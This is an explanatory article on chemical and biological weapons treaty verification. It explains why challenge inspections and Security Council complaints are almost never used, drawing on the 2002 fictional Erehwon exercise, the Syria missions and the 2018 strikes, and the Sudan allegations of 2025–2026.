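# Why states rarely use challenge inspections and complaint procedures in weapons treaties

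## What are challenge inspections and complaint procedures?

Challenge inspections and complaint procedures both let a member of a weapons treaty seek an investigation when it suspects another member of cheating. In a challenge inspection, international inspectors can visit any site in the suspected member's territory at short notice. In a complaint procedure, the member that suspects a violation reports it to a political body and asks that body to investigate.

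The main examples come from two treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to request challenge inspections, but none has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a member can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia filed the first such complaint in 2022, 47 years after the treaty took effect, and it failed.

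### What the two conventions ban

The biological treaty, the older of the two, took effect in March 1975 and now has nearly 190 member states. Members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They also give up the weapons and equipment for delivering them. Whether an activity is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the two activities can look much alike from outside the building.

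The chemical treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges members to destroy any they have. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon also depends on its purpose. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when an aircraft drops barrels of it on soldiers. The treaty has 193 members, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a World Federation of United Nations Associations briefing for student delegates. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it.

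Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention. All members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 member states governs between meetings, and a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, does the daily work under a Director-General. WFUNA lists four verification tasks for the OPCW: assessing members' declarations about their chemicals and plants, regularly inspecting the declared sites, carrying out challenge inspections on request, and investigating alleged use of chemical weapons.

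The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspection system. A few officials in Geneva help members run their meetings and exchange information, but they cannot inspect anything. Under the treaty, a government that suspects its neighbour of preparing plague for use as a weapon can ask questions or complain to the Security Council.

### How a check can start

Arms control agreements differ in their compliance trigger, the event that sets off a check. Most checks follow a schedule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, governments declare plants that make or handle listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors later visit to compare each plant with its declaration. These routine inspections don't imply suspicion. They are also common, with 200 planned in the chemical industry for 2025 and 154 completed in 37 countries by 7 October, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement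 by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

A treaty can also allow each side a set number of inspections, called quota inspections. New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, gave each country up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Neither had to explain why it had picked a particular base. Quota inspections are attractive because a government can check something that worries it without saying that it is worried.

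Under other agreements, an international organisation can itself decide that more inspection is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can ask for a special inspection beyond its routine ones. In 1993 it asked to visit two sites that North Korea had not declared as nuclear, and North Korea refused.

Suppose satellite pictures show a guarded building with heavy ventilation behind a fertiliser plant, and the country has never declared the building. Another member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may name the site, state its suspicion and demand a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors there. The member that makes the demand is called the requesting state, and it makes the accusation under its own name. The member that has to receive the inspectors is called the inspected state.

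No OPCW official can do this in a government's place. In October 2025 the Director-General reminded the Executive Council that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the convention, and that only member states can take decisive action on a credible allegation, according to the OPCW statement. The Secretariat may study news reports and publicly available satellite pictures, but it has to wait for a request from a member or a mandate from the organisation's governing bodies before it can investigate.

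### From a private question to a formal accusation

Governments rarely begin by demanding an inspection. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that deals with doubts about compliance, members should whenever possible try to settle a doubt by exchanging information and consulting each other before demanding an inspection.

The mildest option is for a diplomat to ask a question in private. The next is a clarification request, in which one member formally asks another about a doubtful activity. The member that receives the request has ten days to reply with enough information to answer the concern. If the requesting state would rather not deal with the other government directly, it can send the request through the Executive Council, which must pass it on within 24 hours, and the other government again has ten days to reply.

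If the answer is poor, the requesting state can ask the Council to obtain a fuller one. The Council may then have the Director-General assemble a group of experts, who study the available information but have no right to visit the site. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, it can call for a special session of the Council, and after 60 days without a resolution it can ask for a special session of all the members.

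Mauritania recently made a request that illustrates the clarification step. The *Note Verbale* (2025) of its permanent mission to the OPCW, a formal diplomatic letter dated 4 June 2025, asked the Council to consider reports by other states that combatants had used chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, with the stated aim of helping to clarify the situation. Mauritania offered no finding of its own, and the wording lets Sudan answer without conceding that anyone has accused it.

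A challenge inspection is the strongest of these procedures, but a state need not try the others first. Article IX recommends consultation "without prejudice to the right" to request an inspection, so a member that fears the evidence will vanish may request one immediately. The OPCW's members can also bring a grave case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, which can order measures that the OPCW cannot.

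The biological treaty has fewer steps, with no inspection between consultation and complaint. Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, and they have agreed that any member can call a formal meeting of all members to do so. Article VI lets a member lodge a complaint with the Security Council, with whatever evidence it has. If the Council opens an investigation, every treaty member must cooperate.

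The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty planned frequent routine inspections, but they also wanted inspections on demand because routine inspectors visit only the sites a government has declared. A government that sets out to cheat will leave its secret plant off the declaration and keep the declared plants in order, so even a hundred clean routine inspections would not reveal the secret one. The right to name any site, declared or not, was meant to let inspectors reach such plants.

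Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the declaration was incomplete. After the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW teams investigate further. In August 2025 the teams visited four places that Syria had never declared and that appeared to have links with the programme. Samples from an earlier trip, in April, contained indicators of nerve agents. The OPCW described 12 years of obstruction and deception by the previous authorities. Its Secretariat had suspected this deception for years but had not known the full extent of the programme.

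### How often states have used these procedures

The procedures differ in who can stop them as well as in who can start them. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets a blocking vote for challenge inspections, meaning that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A complaint under the biological treaty needs an approval vote, meaning that an investigation goes ahead only if enough members of the Security Council agree. Any of the council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto an investigation to protect itself or an ally.

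The chemical treaty also provides for investigations of alleged chemical weapons use. A member that believes it is a victim can trigger one by asking the organisation for assistance, and the Director-General must then open the investigation within 24 hours. Other members can trigger the same kind of investigation through a challenge request.

| Procedure | Who may start it | Who can stop it | Use up to December 2026 |
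|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection (Article IX) | Any member | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | Never |
| Chemical investigation of alleged use (Articles IX and X) | A member that says it is the victim, or any member through a challenge request | Nobody has a vote against a victim's request; the blocking vote applies to a challenge request | Never |
| Biological consultation (Article V) | Any member | Nobody can stop the meeting, but any member can prevent an agreed finding | Two formal meetings: Cuba's request in 1997, Russia's in 2022 |
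| Biological complaint to the Security Council (Article VI) | Any member | Any permanent member by veto, or the Council by failing to muster nine of 15 votes | Once: Russia in 2022 |

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a note dated 7 July 2025, provides the most recent official count for the two chemical procedures. No member had requested either one since 1997. The organisation still rehearses both, and in May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise them with live chemical agents. It has also investigated suspected attacks through missions arranged case by case under other mandates. The same note mentions such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

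Sudan has since become the most likely place for a first challenge inspection. The US government determined in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, which Sudan's government denies. By July 2025, Chad, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had joined Mauritania in asking for clarification, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The national committee Sudan set up to investigate said in an interim report, circulated at the OPCW in July 2026, that it had found no evidence for the allegations.

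According to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026), the US ambassador responded to that report by telling the Executive Council that a domestic committee was no substitute for independent verification. The ambassador also called on Sudan to give the Technical Secretariat "unhindered, transparent access". Sudan belongs to the convention, so the United States could have demanded an inspection under Article IX. Instead, it requested voluntary access and imposed sanctions.

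More evidence became public that autumn, but it was not conclusive. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance or establish that a weapon had released it. The Washington Post published documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Specialists who reviewed them for the newspaper found them credible but cautioned that settling the matter would require access to the sites, witnesses and physical evidence, which is the kind of access a challenge inspection is meant to provide.

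According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference on 23 November 2026 that some members had asked for explanations under Article IX. She also said that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help in investigating the reports. Neither Sputnik nor allAfrica, a week later, mentioned a request for a challenge inspection. A request could hardly have stayed secret for long, because all 41 members of the Executive Council would have had to learn of it in time to vote.

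Any request in December 2026 would reach an organisation short of money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and that Dallafior had told staff operational activities would pause that month. The main cause was an unpaid contribution from the United States, which had pressed Sudan in July to let the organisation's staff in.

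## How would a chemical weapons challenge inspection work?

A government that wants a challenge inspection sends a written request to the OPCW's Executive Council and its Director-General at the same time. Unless the Council stops the process within 12 hours, inspectors fly to the accused country, settle the boundary of the site with that country's officials and watch the exits. They then have up to 84 hours inside. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the rights and duties of everyone involved, and the timetable is in Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

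No real challenge inspection has taken place, so the best illustration is a fictional case that 28 experts from eight countries worked through in Washington in May 2002. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reproduces the case and summarizes their discussion. In the scenario, the United States suspects a country called Erehwon of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned complex of about 50 buildings that produces farm chemicals. An American doctor has met a worker who spoke of "gas warfare agents". Eavesdroppers have recorded two managers arguing over a shortage of chemicals, including an ingredient of nerve agents, and infrared pictures show unusual activity at night.

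### The request and the vote to stop it

The request must specify the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and an observer the requesting state would like to send. It must also describe the suspicion, the information behind it and the treaty provisions at stake. A "concern" about a violation is enough, and the requesting state need not reveal its sources. The experts at the workshop doubted that any government would hand over sensitive intelligence, because whatever the Council sees goes to 41 capitals and probably leaks. They expected a requesting state to rely as far as it could on public material such as press reports.

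The requesting state may withhold the exact location until shortly before the Director-General has to give it to the inspected state, which must happen at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land. In the scenario, the United States' request reaches The Hague at 7:45 on a Monday morning and describes only a chemical complex of about 700 acres. Erehwon learns which complex at 4:00 on Tuesday morning, and the first inspectors are due that afternoon.

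In the meantime, the Council can stop the inspection, but this is hard because Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires three quarters of all its members, not just those present, to vote against it. The Council has 41 members, so 31 must vote against the inspection. If at least 11 members support the request, abstain or stay away, the Council cannot block it.

Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, but each still counts towards the Council's 41 members if it has a seat. When both have seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to block it. The Council normally decides matters of substance by two thirds of its full membership (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). If an inspection needed approval under that rule, 28 members would have to vote in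 favour.

Preparations continue while the Council deliberates. In the scenario, it meets at 1 p.m. on Monday and does not have enough votes to stop the Americans. The workshop's participants thought a block was extremely unlikely in real life too. Many delegates worked in Brussels, and some might not reach The Hague or get instructions from home before the 12 hours ran out.

### From the airport to the fence

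The Director-General chooses the inspectors, none of whom may be a citizen of the requesting or the inspected state. The fictional inspection needs 30 of them. The OPCW has found both buying and chartering aircraft too expensive, so the team has to take commercial flights to Erehwon, on which most seats are already taken. Four inspectors travel ahead, and the other 26 follow on three flights the next day with six tonnes of equipment.

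Most of the treaty's deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. Erehwon meets nearly all of them, but acts slowly.

| Step | Treaty limit | Fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the planned arrival | 12 hours 20 minutes before |
| It accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival | 16 hours after |
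| Inspectors reach the boundary | 36 hours after arrival | 33 hours after |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after arrival | 108 hours after |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after entry, unless the inspected state agrees to more | 84 hours after entry |

The two sides first negotiate the boundary, which the treaty calls the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line on a map, at least ten metres outside any building and without cutting through a security fence. The inspected state can propose a different line, but it has to enclose everything inside the first one. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's line stands. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden singles out this negotiation as contentious.

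A government cannot use the new line to exempt a building, because it must give access within the requested perimeter anyway. But a wider line keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait and gives a cheating government more ground to hide things. Erehwon proposes a line that runs along a railway, a main road and the far bank of a river. OPCW headquarters moves the line to the near bank and accepts the rest, because more haggling would take more time.

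Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside. There they may take air, soil and waste-water samples, point instruments at the site, photograph the traffic and examine vehicles as they leave. They may not search people, private cars on their way out, or anything going in. During one trial inspection at a commercial plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left together, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. A manager could have driven out with incriminating files without being searched.

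The inspected state has to watch the site's exits itself before the inspectors get there, starting no later than 12 hours after they arrive in the country. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

The longest wait is for entry to the site. A government gets 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and up to 108 hours afterwards, so it can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting them in. The US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, according to Tucker, though others disputed this. An innocent government may need some of that time to find out who owns the plant, obtain a decent map and put unrelated secrets away, but the delay also gives a guilty one time to remove evidence.

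Inspections move faster at sites that the government has already declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these sites they can enter after no more than three hours of briefing and planning. The full delay therefore applies to undeclared sites, which challenge inspections were chiefly meant to reach.

### What a government may hide

Managed access is the set of rules for inspecting inside the site. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. When it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

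Suppose the government really uses the guarded, heavily ventilated building behind a fertiliser plant to develop a secret coating that hides military aircraft from radar. Before the inspectors come in, staff can lock away papers, log off the computers and drape sheets over the test panels. They can insist that only one inspector enter the most sensitive room, and that samples be tested only for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The inspector might look under the edge of a sheet, follow the ventilation ducts to a paint booth, and take a wipe from the booth that shows no trace of nerve agent. The inspectors would then have good reason to believe the government's account without learning the coating's formula.

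The same rules are useful to a government with something to hide. On the third day in Erehwon, officials tell the inspectors that a laboratory does confidential government work and that they may see five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. The five rooms are empty and dimly lit, with fume cupboards. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The officials refuse because its rooms were not among the five chosen.

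Random selection works well for a row of identical storage bunkers, where a few can stand for the rest, but badly in a laboratory, where the evidence may be in a single room. If one of the 15 rooms held the evidence, a draw of five would miss it two times out of three. Several participants said the team should have insisted on walking through the whole building with the doors open and then choosing five rooms to examine closely.

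According to Tucker's summary, managed access reconciles security with inspection less neatly than its advocates suggest, because only the inspected state asks for it and inspectors grow suspicious when that state asks for too much. But the inspectors have some leverage, since they can refuse a proposed restriction and must report how much access and cooperation they received.

### What inspectors can learn in 84 hours

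The 84 hours run day and night. The workshop's participants pictured each inspector spending eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight writing up and helping the others, and eight sleeping. Some of the team must guard the gates throughout.

Chemical analysis is slow. Setting up the mobile laboratory takes four to six hours, and the Technical Secretariat estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site per inspection. Results arrive in time if the inspectors take the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which leaves the first day and a half for deciding where to take them. For samples taken later, they need an extension or an outside laboratory.

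Software can also limit what the chemists see. To protect trade secrets, the OPCW required programs that hide part of the result, and the inspected state could negotiate how much. At the strictest setting, the machine showed only whether a chemical from the treaty's most dangerous category was present, not which one. The chemists could not then tell whether the match was exact or whether the machine was working properly. A nerve agent missing from the treaty's lists would not show up. The participants proposed that inspectors instead run the full analysis while the host's officials watched.

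Documents and conversations may reveal more than samples. Inspectors can use purchase orders, overtime sheets and production logs to check whether a plant buys and makes what it claims to, then ask about any discrepancies. This requires people who can read the local language. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they followed about three quarters of what they heard. The OPCW also did not recruit specialists in searching computers.

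An inspected state can obstruct much of an inspection without openly refusing it. Erehwon sends all the workers home, saying this will make it easier to move around. The inspectors can then interview only the manager, and nobody on site knows where the keys are. On the last day, officials refuse to allow samples from what look like drums of chemical waste. They offer water from the treatment plant instead, and the software restricts the results of the analysis. The inspectors detect no listed chemicals and leave with several questions unanswered. Even the American evidence remains ambiguous, since the waste-treatment plant runs around the clock and might account for the activity at night.

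The experts did not regard such an outcome as a failure. They thought a cheating state would almost certainly keep inspectors away from a building full of chemical shells, because obstruction would do it less political damage than discovery. An inspection might realistically turn up a pattern of anomalies, or what Tucker calls a "whiff of cordite". They advised the requesting state to say at the outset that it wanted a concern clarified, that it did not expect to catch anyone red-handed, and that finding nothing would not prove innocence.

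### The observer, the report and the price of abuse

The requesting state may send an observer, who can be its own citizen or come from another member state. The observer can follow the inspection, advise the team and keep in touch with the nearest embassy, but sees only what the inspected state allows. The observer can also confidentially give the inspectors intelligence that was too sensitive to put in the request. The requesting state pays for the observer's stay. The inspected state may refuse an observer, but the refusal goes into the final report.

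Hosts have reason to be wary of observers, who do not have the inspectors' duty of confidentiality. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of a cover-up.

The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the Director-General passes it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential details and can suggest changes, but the Secretariat decides which changes to accept. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection and goes to every member of the convention.

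The inspectors report facts, and the Council then considers whether a violation has occurred, whether the request fell within the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection. The requesting and inspected states may both take part in this review, although neither could vote on whether the inspection should go ahead. Trapp, a chemist who advised during the negotiations, finds the treaty vague about who ultimately decides whether a violation has occurred. Some negotiators wanted to leave that judgement to each government, while others expected the Council to make it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has the power to decide, which would require the votes of 28 of its 41 members.

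If a member fails to correct the problem, the full conference of members can suspend some of that member's rights under the treaty. It can also recommend joint measures against the member, short of force.

At the end of the workshop's scenario, Erehwon's deputy foreign minister calls the inspection frivolous and abusive, and demands that the United States repay Erehwon's expenses and lost profits and add punitive damages for the bad publicity. Under Article IX, however, a government that requests an inspection in good faith risks little money. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should bear any of "the financial implications of the challenge inspection". The article mentions no fines, damages or loss of the right to make another request. A finding of abuse needs the same 28 votes, and nothing in Article IX makes a request abusive merely because the inspectors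 found no violation.

### How negotiators arrived at this design

The procedure is a compromise between an American proposal for very intrusive inspections and the desire of every government, including the American one, to keep its secrets. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide to the talks up to 1989 from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a long deadlock over inspections. Western governments wanted mandatory visits, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each country to do most of its own checking and be free to refuse a request for an inspection. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (February 1984) argued for adding a "challenge element" to the routine visits.

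Two months later George Bush, then the US vice-president, presented a draft treaty in Geneva with what Washington called an "open invitation" to inspect. Governments would be able to demand inspections "anywhere, anytime", a slogan that the Christian Science Monitor reported that July. The newspaper also reported critics' fears that the demand could kill the talks. Smithson recalls in *Still Rudderless*, an essay on the treaty's first two years, that the proposal shocked other governments. The superpowers still monitored arms agreements with satellites and spies, and had not yet carried out even routine inspections on each other's soil.

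The American draft was narrower than the slogan. States could not refuse inspections of government and military sites, but these came with 48 hours' notice, and only a panel of five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could trigger one. The draft kept a right to refuse inspections of private premises, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. This suited the United States, where the chemical industry was mostly private, much better than the Soviet Union, where the state owned everything. The United States amended the draft in 1986 to include private plants that worked for the government, but the Soviet Union wanted every private plant covered, including those of American companies abroad.

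In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted "mandatory challenge inspections without right of refusal", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That December, the FAS newsletter reported that the Soviets had unexpectedly agreed to all the main provisions of the 1984 verification plan. Two years later the American and Soviet governments agreed on detailed procedures, drawing on their experience of inspecting each other's missile sites.

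Once the Soviet Union agreed, Western governments had to think seriously about inspectors at their own secret sites. In September 1991, *Arms Control*, a report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, listed the unsettled question of how to carry out the inspections among the obstacles to a treaty. By then Washington had backed away from its original demand. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, describes this as a unilateral concession that helped speed up the talks. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992.

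The resulting treaty weakened the American draft by giving inspected states managed access and several days to prepare. But it also strengthened the draft by extending mandatory inspections to private property and dropping the requirement that a panel approve each request.

### What the trial inspections taught

Britain tested challenge inspections before there was a treaty. By November 1990 it had completed six practice inspections at government sites over two years, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament. Ministers wanted to know whether a country could show its innocence at a sensitive site without revealing its secrets, and they sent the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Other countries also held practice inspections. A Polish delegate told the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, that Polish inspectors had visited two Soviet military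 bases in Poland in April 1991, partly to rehearse the draft rules and partly to confirm that the Soviet Union kept no chemical weapons there.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the British lessons for the 2002 workshop. The main one was that some form of access is possible in every building, however secret, if the staff prepare it carefully. A host should be as open as it can wherever no secrets are at stake, so that inspectors trust it when it has to refuse a request. It should check its answers rather than guess, because a wrong answer looks like a lie. Some hosts were so eager to help that the inspectors felt they were being steered and became suspicious.

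Walker also advised inspectors to go first to the places that matter, follow the paperwork, look for inconsistencies and ask the host to explain them. They shouldn't let the use of equipment dominate the inspection, and they should remember that pushiness and defensiveness soon damage relations between inspectors and hosts.

These lessons come from exercises in which nobody faced a real accusation. They support the claim that managed access can protect an honest host, but they are much weaker evidence that it can expose a state determined to cheat. By 2002 at least eight countries, including India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trials. All used teams of about ten people, too few to test arrangements for the flights, beds, radios and interpreters that a team of 30 would need.

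### When national law gets in the way

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection. A government may shield secrets during the inspection, but it may not turn the inspectors away. However, the law Congress passed in 1998 to put the convention into effect lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" (22 U.S.C. § 6727). A president who used this power would break the treaty while complying with American law.

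If the owner of a private site in the United States does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred or that evidence of one is present. If several owners share a site and all refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each. Under the convention, the requesting state needs only a concern about compliance, so its request could satisfy the OPCW but fall short in an American court, particularly if it withheld its best intelligence. The convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it decides how much access to give, but a state that limits access for this reason must find another way to address the concern.

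According to Tucker, most other countries require no warrant from a magistrate. Smithson said the exemptions in the American law were one of the ways the United States had set other members a bad example.

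## What have states done instead of asking for one?

Governments that suspected a chemical weapons violation have made public accusations, imposed sanctions, opened criminal investigations and, in Syria's case, fired missiles. When they wanted an inspection, they usually settled for a mission that the country concerned had agreed to receive. The OPCW improvised most of these missions during the Syrian civil war.

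### The charge against Iran

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran, a fellow member of the convention, of still making chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Greengarden notes that Washington never requested an inspection, and cites Tucker's guess that it did not want to reveal the intelligence behind the charge. Unlike a public accusation, a request would have had to name a site in Iran and give some basis for suspecting it. Without an inspection, other governments could only take the American estimate on trust or reject it.

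### The missed destruction deadlines

Many early breaches of the convention involved paperwork. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing. The United States was late declaring its chemical industry because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law. According to Trapp, the OPCW was keen to avoid the label "non-compliance" and the ill feeling it might cause. Its officials assumed that late members lacked staff or expertise, and offered them training, visits and help with drafting laws.

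The OPCW took the same approach to a much more serious breach. The convention required countries with chemical weapons to destroy them by 29 April 2007, or by 29 April 2012 at the latest if they were granted an extension. Well before 2012, it was clear that Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, would miss even the extended deadline. Both would then be openly in breach of one of the treaty's basic duties.

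The members negotiated for more than a year over how to respond. In December 2011 they decided to leave the obligation in force and told the late countries to finish as soon as possible. Those countries had to set a completion date, report regularly and receive visits from the Executive Council. The decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. The negotiators left out any reference to Article XII, which deals with sanctions. They also chose not to amend the deadline, because doing so would have made the delay look normal.

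By early 2021, only the United States still had declared weapons to destroy (Masterson, 2021, *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*). It finished in July 2023. The tactful approach worked, but conditions were favourable. The late countries admitted the delay, and OPCW inspectors were already in their destruction plants checking what went in, so nobody had to discover a hidden stockpile or prove who owned it.

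### Missions that Syria agreed to

Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed what the American government counted as more than 1,400 people at Ghouta, near Damascus. The UN Secretary-General was responsible for the investigation, and OPCW inspectors supported it. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and at Russia's urging, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. By June 2014 a joint mission of the OPCW and the UN had shipped the last of the declared stockpile out of the country.

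A clause in the Executive Council's September 2013 decision on destroying Syria's chemical weapons let any member name a further site that it believed had been part of the Syrian programme. The Technical Secretariat then had to inspect the site as soon as possible, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. Trapp notes that this went well beyond an ordinary challenge inspection, because the Council had no power to stop the visit. No member ever used the clause, so fear of a blocking vote cannot fully explain why governments did not name suspect sites in Syria.

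Reports of chlorine attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, and doubts grew about whether the government had declared everything. The treaty lets a victim state ask for an investigation of alleged use, but the suspected attacker was the victims' own government. Any other member could have demanded a challenge inspection. According to Trapp, members seem to have feared the political risk, and a failed first attempt could have damaged the procedure.

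Instead, the Director-General consulted the main governments informally and set up two new bodies, which did not require any member to make a formal accusation. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used in reported attacks, but it could not say who had used them. The Declaration Assessment Team examined Syria's declaration for gaps and questioned Syrian officials about them. Their authority came from the Director-General's general powers under the convention and from an agreement with the Syrian government, and the Executive Council endorsed both bodies afterwards.

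This dependence on Syria's consent limited both the Fact-Finding Mission and the Declaration Assessment Team. OPCW members had not negotiated terms of reference for either body, so both relied on what the Syrian government, and later the Russian one, was willing to support. The Fact-Finding Mission had nonetheless examined more than 100 reported incidents by 2018, according to Masterson, but the Declaration Assessment Team made less and less progress. In April 2018 the OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate, and discoveries after Assad's fall showed that it was inaccurate.

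To find out who was behind the attacks, the UN Security Council voted unanimously in 2015 to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. It investigated ten incidents and blamed the Syrian government for four of them and the Islamic State group for two. One of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that killed dozens of civilians in April 2017. Russia vetoed the extension of the mechanism's mandate later that year.

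The OPCW's Executive Council was just as divided. In November 2017 it considered two rival draft decisions. Russia and Iran proposed one that questioned the investigators' work on Khan Shaykhun. The United States, Colombia, Estonia and Saudi Arabia proposed the other, which held the Syrian government responsible and listed steps it had to take. The Council could not agree on a common position.

### The Barzah inspections and the air strikes of April 2018

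In one case the Executive Council did order inspections of a suspect site, the Barzah centre outside Damascus. The centre belonged to the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which the US Treasury described as the agency responsible for developing Syria's unconventional weapons. In November 2016 the Council told inspectors to visit Barzah twice a year and take samples there until it told them to stop. They were to have access to every building and room. A single decision covered all the visits, so nobody had to make a new accusation each time.

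Greengarden reconstructs the first visit from OPCW reports. On 19 January 2017 the Secretariat told Syria that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to set out, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. Syria had 37 days' notice, compared with about five in a challenge inspection. The inspectors did not see every part of the centre on that visit, and the OPCW's report did not explain why.

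The inspectors returned in November 2017. In March 2018 the Director-General reported that samples from the two latest inspections had shown no chemicals on the treaty's lists and that inspectors had seen no activity that broke the treaty.

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites in Syria, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre. The Pentagon said the strikes had hit the "heart" of Syria's chemical weapons programme, but scientists who worked at Barzah told reporters that it developed medicines.

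The OPCW's findings from 2017 are evidence against the Pentagon's claim but do not disprove it. The long notice would have let Syria remove anything incriminating, and a laboratory can help a weapons programme without storing nerve agents. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists, and a pharmaceutical laboratory may have good reasons to keep it.

The OPCW had sent its Fact-Finding Mission to Syria two days before the air strikes. Explosives and a hostile crowd kept the team out of Douma for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. Its final report came in March 2019, more than ten months after the strikes, and concluded that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

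### Should a challenge inspection have come first?

Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at the environmental group Green Cross, asked Greengarden why the United States did not have these places inspected if it knew enough about them to bomb them. Greengarden argues that it should have, and that Barzah was the natural site to choose.

The United States knew the location of the three buildings well enough to aim 76 missiles at them, so it could have marked the boundary of an inspection site on a map. It also had little need to reveal secret intelligence, because Syrians had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks online. Greengarden counts 12 members of the Executive Council that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, one more than was needed to defeat a vote to block the request. The United States could have sent an observer to see whether the search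 was thorough, and the inspectors could have checked ventilation filters and looked for residues that are hard to remove in a few days. Syria would also have had to record the vehicles leaving the site.

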